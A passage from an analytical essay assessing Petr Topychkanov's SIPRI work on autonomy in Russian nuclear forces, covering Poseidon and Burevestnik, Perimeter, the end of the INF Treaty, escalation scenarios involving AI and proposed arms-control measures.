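Topychkanov's 2019 essay describes Poseidon as supervised from start to end, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 SIPRI report's description of it as operating without continuous supervision after activation. The essay may describe what the designers intended, and the report what they expected in practice. A vehicle that makes contact once a day would fit only the later description. The 2020 reading is more plausible, given the physics, and it is compatible with Topychkanov's claim about a human in the loop only if human control ends at launch.

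### The Burevestnik cruise missile

Burevestnik, which is also nuclear-powered, can reportedly change course by itself to avoid missile defences. This too is autonomy in navigation, and a missile could do it with a stored map and a few preset rules. The 2020 report does not claim that Burevestnik chooses its own targets.

Burevestnik flies through air, so radio can reach it, although an enemy can jam the signal. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, the Russian analyst Dmitry Kornev says it can stay airborne for months awaiting orders, but its longest reported flight, on 21 October 2025, lasted 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres. To keep a missile waiting in the air for months, Russia would also need a safe way to bring it down with its reactor running if the order never came.

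Its test record gives little reason for confidence. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. The October 2025 flight seems to have been the first successful long flight. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one missile was lost at sea and that the attempt to recover it in 2019 killed five scientists and two soldiers. It also describes a suspected launch site beside a warhead store near Cherepovets, north of Moscow, where Russia had finished only four of nine apparent launcher garages by March 2026.

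### Why choose unmanned delivery?

In the 2019 SIPRI volume, Michael Horowitz argues that a state's choice depends largely on how secure it believes its second-strike capability is. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike has more reason to take people out of the process. It may also fear that an enemy will hack its communications in a crisis, and a vehicle that carries its own instructions has no link for the enemy to attack.

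Topychkanov treats the missing communications link as a problem for the commander, while for Horowitz it may be part of the weapon's appeal. Horowitz still thinks such weapons are risky because they remove positive human control, meaning that nobody has to act for the weapon to be used. An enemy could also feed them false signals or capture them, and their software may fail in conditions its designers did not expect.

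He contrasts Russia with the United States. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who headed the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role. The commander of Russia's long-range aviation had said in 2012 that Russia could field an unmanned nuclear bomber by the 2040s. Horowitz attributes the difference to Russia's relative insecurity, above all its fear of American conventional superiority.

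Russia isn't weak in nuclear weapons, which is an objection to Horowitz's argument. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, and US Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2018 that Poseidon would not change the balance because Russia could already hit American cities. The argument works better if it is about Russia's future position. When Putin presented Poseidon in 2018, he complained that American missile defences would eventually make Russia's arsenal worthless, and an underwater weapon avoids those defences. But this doesn't explain why Russia chose such an expensive solution. The analyst Michael Kofman, whom Lemmer quotes, thinks improving existing missiles would have been "infinitely cheaper".

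Bargaining may be part of the explanation. In 2025, Russian experts told Russian media that Poseidon and Burevestnik should push Washington back into arms control talks. A weapon can serve this purpose without working very well or having any particular level of autonomy.

### Is there AI on board?

There is no good public evidence of machine learning on Poseidon. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi (2026) calls it Russia's "AI-enabled doomsday drone" and says it has the intelligence to evade ocean defences. Her only source is an online news article about why the United States supposedly has no defence against it. She cites no sensor, computer or test result to support the label.

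Topychkanov and his co-authors may have encouraged this kind of reading by listing Poseidon in their inventory of AI, which also counts plain automation.

Mönch's item mentions small Russian underwater vehicles called Galtel that made significant use of AI while mapping the seabed off Syria. This is evidence that Russian engineers have put AI into underwater vehicles, but not that they have put it into Poseidon. Ifri's *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (2026) says that underwater drones in general had barely begun to move from automation to autonomy by March 2026, and expects the change to rely heavily on AI. Poseidon does not depend on that change, because a torpedo can follow a preset course to a harbour with conventional navigation equipment. Sutton also dates the project to about twenty years before he wrote, long before the current wave of machine learning.

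### Tests and deployment by late 2026

Topychkanov wrote in 2019 that underwater trials of Poseidon's engines had begun in late 2018 and that the weapon was due to enter service before the end of 2027. Trials have gone slowly since then. Kristensen and colleagues list an apparently aborted test in November 2022, the ejection of a mock-up from the submarine Belgorod in January 2023 and possibly another test that June.

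The most important test came in late October 2025. Putin said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched Poseidon and the drone's reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time". Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* (2025) calls this a meaningful milestone but notes that Russia released no instrument data. Even by Putin's account, this was a test of propulsion. He did not claim that anyone had redirected or recalled the vehicle under way, so the test does not answer Topychkanov's question about control.

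The submarines are late as well. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed for Poseidon, put to sea in August 2026. The table combines his account with that of Kristensen and colleagues.

| Submarine | Earlier plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgorod, converted from an older design | First operational carrier | In the navy since July 2022; used for Poseidon tests |
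| Khabarovsk | In service in 2020 | Launched in November 2025; sea trials since August 2026 |
| Orenburg | Delivery by 2027 | Under construction since 2025; no launch date published |

Russia reportedly plans to deploy up to 32 Poseidons on four submarines, or up to eight on each, but Belgorod and Khabarovsk reportedly carry only six each. The Pacific Fleet, which is to receive Khabarovsk, was still building its Poseidon facility in August 2026.

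Official statements about Poseidon's readiness have been inconsistent. On 4 November 2025 Putin announced that Poseidon and Burevestnik were ready for deployment, according to Cole. In March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational. On 26 July Putin said that Russia was still moving towards completing the work and putting Poseidon on combat duty, RIA Novosti reported. The experts in Izvestia expected Khabarovsk to reach the navy in one or two years and the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

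Topychkanov's date could still prove correct if the navy formally accepts a few Poseidons for Belgorod by the end of 2027. Regular patrols by then look unlikely, because they would require at least one carrier to be at sea at all times and Russia has only Belgorod in service.

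## Topychkanov's argument about the risks to strategic stability

Topychkanov brings up Poseidon near the end of an argument about where Russian nuclear planning might be heading. The argument begins with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When his SIPRI essay appeared in 2019, Washington had already announced that it was leaving the treaty. He reasons as follows:

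1. Without the treaty, the United States can put such missiles back in Europe, within reach of Russia's nuclear forces.
2. An American first strike would then destroy more of those forces, and missile defences might stop some of what was left.
3. Perimeter, which exists to launch everything that survives, would have little to launch.
4. A "defensive" posture, built on retaliation, would deter less well. Moscow would be tempted by an "offensive" one that allows a limited, pre-emptive nuclear strike.
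5. Autonomy would lose its central place in early warning and retaliation and spread in strike weapons.

The point about Perimeter comes from the retired general Viktor Esin, whose doubts about the system depended on the United States leaving the treaty and deploying the missiles. According to the headline of his November 2018 interview, Russia would then have to replace "launch under attack" with a doctrine of pre-emptive strike. Topychkanov writes more cautiously that Russia's posture was still defensive in 2019 but "may become offensive".

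### How many warheads would survive?

The Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads in 1985, when Perimeter entered service. Topychkanov compares this with about 6,850 Russian warheads in 2018, of which 1,420 were deployed. He concludes that the part of the arsenal left after an American attack would be too small for mass retaliation.

The comparison makes Russia's decline look more dangerous than it was. The 1985 figure covers the whole Soviet stockpile, including thousands of short-range weapons that could not reach the United States. The American arsenal also shrank after 1985, so the United States has fewer warheads to attack with.

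Topychkanov doesn't estimate how many weapons would survive. If 10 per cent of the 1,420 did, Russia would have 142 left, and if 20 per cent did, 284. For comparison, Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) write in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, that American planners in the Cold War thought they had to be able to deliver 400 warheads to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later cut the number to 200. Russian definitions of unacceptable damage are roughly similar.

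By this standard, 142 warheads are too few, while 284 would meet the lower threshold of 200 if missile defences stopped fewer than three in ten. About 14 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would have to survive to leave 200, and 28 per cent to leave 400.

But the planners were asking what it would take to stop a society from recovering, and much less would probably deter leaders. With 142 warheads, Russia could hit each of the hundred largest American cities. China has long relied on the mere possibility that it would retaliate, although Kaushal and Dolzikova think this may be changing. Topychkanov is probably right that Russia could no longer retaliate on the Soviet scale, but the threat of a smaller retaliation might still deter an attack.

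A survival rate as low as 10 per cent also looks pessimistic, because some of Russia's warheads are on submarines and mobile launchers. In the 2020 SIPRI report, Topychkanov and his co-authors discuss the fear that cheap autonomous vessels will make missile submarines easy to find. Naval experts reportedly view this fear with "extreme scepticism", since sea water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones watching the narrow passages that submarines use are a more realistic threat. In a 2025 SIPRI paper on non-nuclear military AI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term.

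Esin's worry is more convincing if it is about how much time Russia would have to respond. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that a ballistic missile or glide vehicle fired from eastern Germany could reach Moscow in five minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile from the United States. If Russia plans to fire while an attack is under way, as the headline of Esin's interview implies, the time its leaders have to act matters more than the number of weapons that would survive. Missiles in Europe would remove most of that time, which would make Perimeter more important as a backup.

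### Would Moscow turn to limited pre-emption?

Topychkanov writes that these risks "have made the Russian authorities contemplate" an offensive posture. His evidence is thin. He relies on Esin, who had retired, and on a remark from October 2018 in which Putin promises retaliation. The five authors repeat the claim in 2020, but their footnote leads back to Topychkanov's essay, so it shouldn't count as a second source. They also report a view that Russian statements leave room for both postures.

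Russian interest in limited nuclear use is also much older than the INF dispute. Kaushal and Dolzikova trace it to the 1990s, when Russia's conventional forces were far weaker than NATO's. In the 1999 Zapad exercise, Russian forces simulated nuclear strikes on NATO military targets. Russia was also working on low-yield warheads at the time.

Kaushal and Dolzikova contradict Topychkanov more directly in their main argument, which is that a country can fire one or two nuclear weapons to frighten an enemy into stopping only if it is confident of surviving the retaliation. If Russia believes that the United States could destroy most of its arsenal, a small strike would be a serious mistake, because it would invite the attack Russia fears and give up surprise. Even fitting a few warheads to missiles as a warning could provoke a first strike. Major General Andrei Sterlin of the Russian General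 Staff and two colleagues wrote in 2019 that strategic stability is the "substructure" on which coercion at lower levels depends.

On this view, fear of a first strike should make Russia less willing to plan for limited use of nuclear weapons. Kaushal and Dolzikova cite as support Russia's 2020 nuclear policy, which left out earlier language about flexible use and stressed the launch of any ballistic missile against Russia. That includes a missile carrying the American W76-2, a warhead of about five kilotons. Because the same type of submarine missile also carries much larger warheads, Russian officers could not tell from the launch which kind was coming.

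They think a frightened Russia might use nuclear weapons on a larger scale to protect the rest of its arsenal, rather than hold back. Topychkanov may therefore be right that American missiles in Europe would push Russia towards striking first, but wrong to expect the strike to be limited.

He also expects Perimeter to matter less under an offensive posture. He sees "no political or military sense" in such a system once Russia has used some of its weapons and lost others to retaliation. However, a limited strike can work only if the enemy is afraid to respond with its full arsenal, and Perimeter is one reason for that fear.

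### Is Poseidon a weapon for limited use?

Topychkanov presents Poseidon as one of the new capabilities that limited nuclear use would require. It is a poor example, because a government planning a limited strike would want a small, fast weapon under close control. Poseidon's reported 2-megaton warhead is about 400 times as powerful as the W76-2. It would take days to cross an ocean, by which time the crisis could have ended or become much worse, and Russia might be unable to recall it.

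Poseidon makes more sense as a retaliatory weapon, because retaliation has to reach its target but doesn't have to be fast. Kaushal and Dolzikova describe it as a hedge against an American first strike. Because the Russian navy's 2017 strategy made destroying an enemy fleet with nuclear weapons one of its core tasks, limited use is most plausible against a carrier group far from land, though a missile would get there sooner.

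Russia is building more autonomous strike weapons, as Topychkanov expected, but apparently to make its retaliation more certain, which weakens his forecast about autonomy. In 2020 he and his co-authors listed unmanned submarines among the systems that could strengthen stability, because they are hard to destroy in a first strike. They also listed autonomous nuclear delivery among the dangers, because people might lose control of the weapon. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, could have both effects.

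### The forecast and events since 2019

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Washington said it was leaving because Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Topychkanov's essay does not mention. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced a plan to station American long-range conventional missiles in Germany from 2026. Russia had promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. It had already fired one such missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and at the end of 2025 it announced that the Oreshnik was on duty in Belarus. Topychkanov was right that the end of the treaty could bring such missiles back to Europe, though he discussed only American ones.

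Russia has not announced the offensive posture Topychkanov thought possible. Its 2024 doctrine lists drone attacks among those that could lead to a nuclear response. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes the doctrine's aim of keeping an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place of retaliatory action". The doctrine still describes retaliation, although a government that planned to strike first would have little reason to say so.

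Zatsepina also gives a reason to doubt that Russian planners separate the two postures as clearly as Topychkanov does. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it can include acting before the enemy does. If planners understand deterrence this way, Russia could move towards pre-emption without formally changing its posture.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russia can now load stored warheads onto existing missiles, so more would survive an attack. But the United States can do the same and attack with more. Extra warheads on a missile in a silo also make the silo a more tempting target. The end of the treaty makes Topychkanov's figure of 1,420 a less useful guide, but it does not clearly make Russia safer or weaker.

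His warning that conventional weapons could help to destroy Russia's nuclear forces has held up best, although the attacks came from an unexpected country. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describes concern in Russian writing about what AI-enabled conventional weapons could do to nuclear forces. Russia has not responded to the Ukrainian strikes with nuclear weapons.

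Russia seems to be extending automation to other areas while keeping it in early warning and retaliation. It has been replacing its warning satellites and has apparently built a huge new complex for Perimeter.

### Fear of AI that does not work yet

In his 2019 essay, Topychkanov mainly treats Russia's use of autonomy as a result of its posture, meaning its decisions about how it would fight. In 2020, he and his co-authors also considered how AI could change a country's posture. A government may believe that an adversary's AI will one day find its submarines or stop its missiles, and react years before the technology works. It would struggle to check what the adversary's AI can do, because AI is software and two drones that look the same may run very different programs.

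Such a government might join an AI race, build more nuclear weapons, change its doctrine, put its forces on higher alert or automate its launch procedures. The authors' Russian example is a debate that followed the United States' 2014 Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. According to one study they cite, Russia intended to respond with a wide range of nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much of this was about AI. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, attributes Russia's new nuclear delivery systems to American missile defence.

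In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) compared how Americans and Russians talk about the subject. According to Zatsepina, they found that Russian leaders often say AI will stay under human control, but also describe Western military AI as a direct threat and stress the need to catch up. The SIPRI authors worried that this kind of fear might lead a country to lower its safety standards. Machine-learning systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, and in 2020 the SIPRI authors knew of no reliable way to test them.

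### How a crisis could escalate

The 2020 report draws on workshops where experts discussed how AI could contribute to nuclear war. In one scenario, officers faced a false alarm like the one in 1983 and trusted a machine-learning system too much. A Russian participant replied that such alarms "happen all the time" and that nuclear powers guard against them by requiring confirmation from several systems. Others doubted that every country would have the money or the will to do this. People can also trust a machine too little, and the report cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example.

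In another scenario, underwater sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States sees this and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and told nobody. Every government acts on real information, and the scenario does not require the AI to make any decision about weapons.

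The participants were more sceptical about a government launching a first strike because an AI system predicted an attack. A Russian expert pointed out that there is nothing to train such a system on, because nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly argued in June 2025 that AI can predict where a missile will land much better than it can judge what an enemy intends. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but there are still too few real cases to train them on.

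Many participants found it easier to believe that a country losing a conventional war, partly because of its enemy's AI, would turn to nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz had similarly written in the 2019 SIPRI volume that a state that fears losing "at machine speed" may adopt launch on warning or even strike first. He attributed this risk more to the speed of war than to autonomy itself, and thought hypersonic missiles could have the same effect.

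The five authors concluded that AI alone is unlikely to trigger nuclear use, and that political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much. The Murmansk scenario supports this conclusion, because a stray drone is dangerous only when both sides already expect the worst. Horowitz (2026) goes further and questions the pessimists, who in his view generally make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will affect weapons and doctrine. Stefanovich also refuses to call any of these technologies simply stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on how countries use them.

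Zatsepina is more worried. She argues that if Russian and Western officials mean different things by deterrence, AI systems built on their assumptions could misread the other side's signals faster than people would. She is warning about what might happen and makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. She quotes a group of experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre who in 2021 wanted AI to help analyse the situation for decisions on using strategic nuclear forces. Under their proposal, officials would make the final choice, but they would be relying on the AI's analysis of the crisis.

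### Remedies

When SIPRI published the 2020 report, Topychkanov warned against overestimating the danger from AI. He added that "we also must not underestimate the risk of doing nothing", according to SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*. He and his co-authors recommended four kinds of measures:

- **Awareness:** Officials, scientists and companies from different regions should agree on basic terms and on what the risks are.
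- **Openness:** Governments should publish their plans for military AI and explain what limits they place on it in their nuclear forces.
- **Cooperation:** Nuclear powers should work together on problems such as testing AI systems for safety.
- **Limits:** They should agree on what AI may not do in nuclear forces, starting with a possible ban on fully automated nuclear command.

The authors also favoured lower alert levels and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but thought Russia and the United States were unlikely to accept either. The war in Ukraine and the end of New START have made agreement even harder.

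A ban on automated command would cover Perimeter if it can launch without a final human decision. Such a ban would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the computer code and no nuclear power is likely to let them. The paper suggests that states could do without inspections, as they did in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention.

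Stefanovich calls American pressure for "meaningful human control" of nuclear command "rather cynical", because the US military wants AI in its own nuclear systems. The two positions are compatible, since a country can use AI to process warning data and still leave the launch decision to a person. His proposals are close to the SIPRI proposals. He wants countries to share a glossary, state publicly what they consider unacceptable and be more open about how they use decision-support software, including in early warning.

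Russia could adopt some of the technical safeguards without an international agreement, and it would benefit even if no other country did the same. For example, the SIPRI report recommends that early-warning systems combine different types of sensors with algorithms trained on different data, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect them all, and that trained people check the results.
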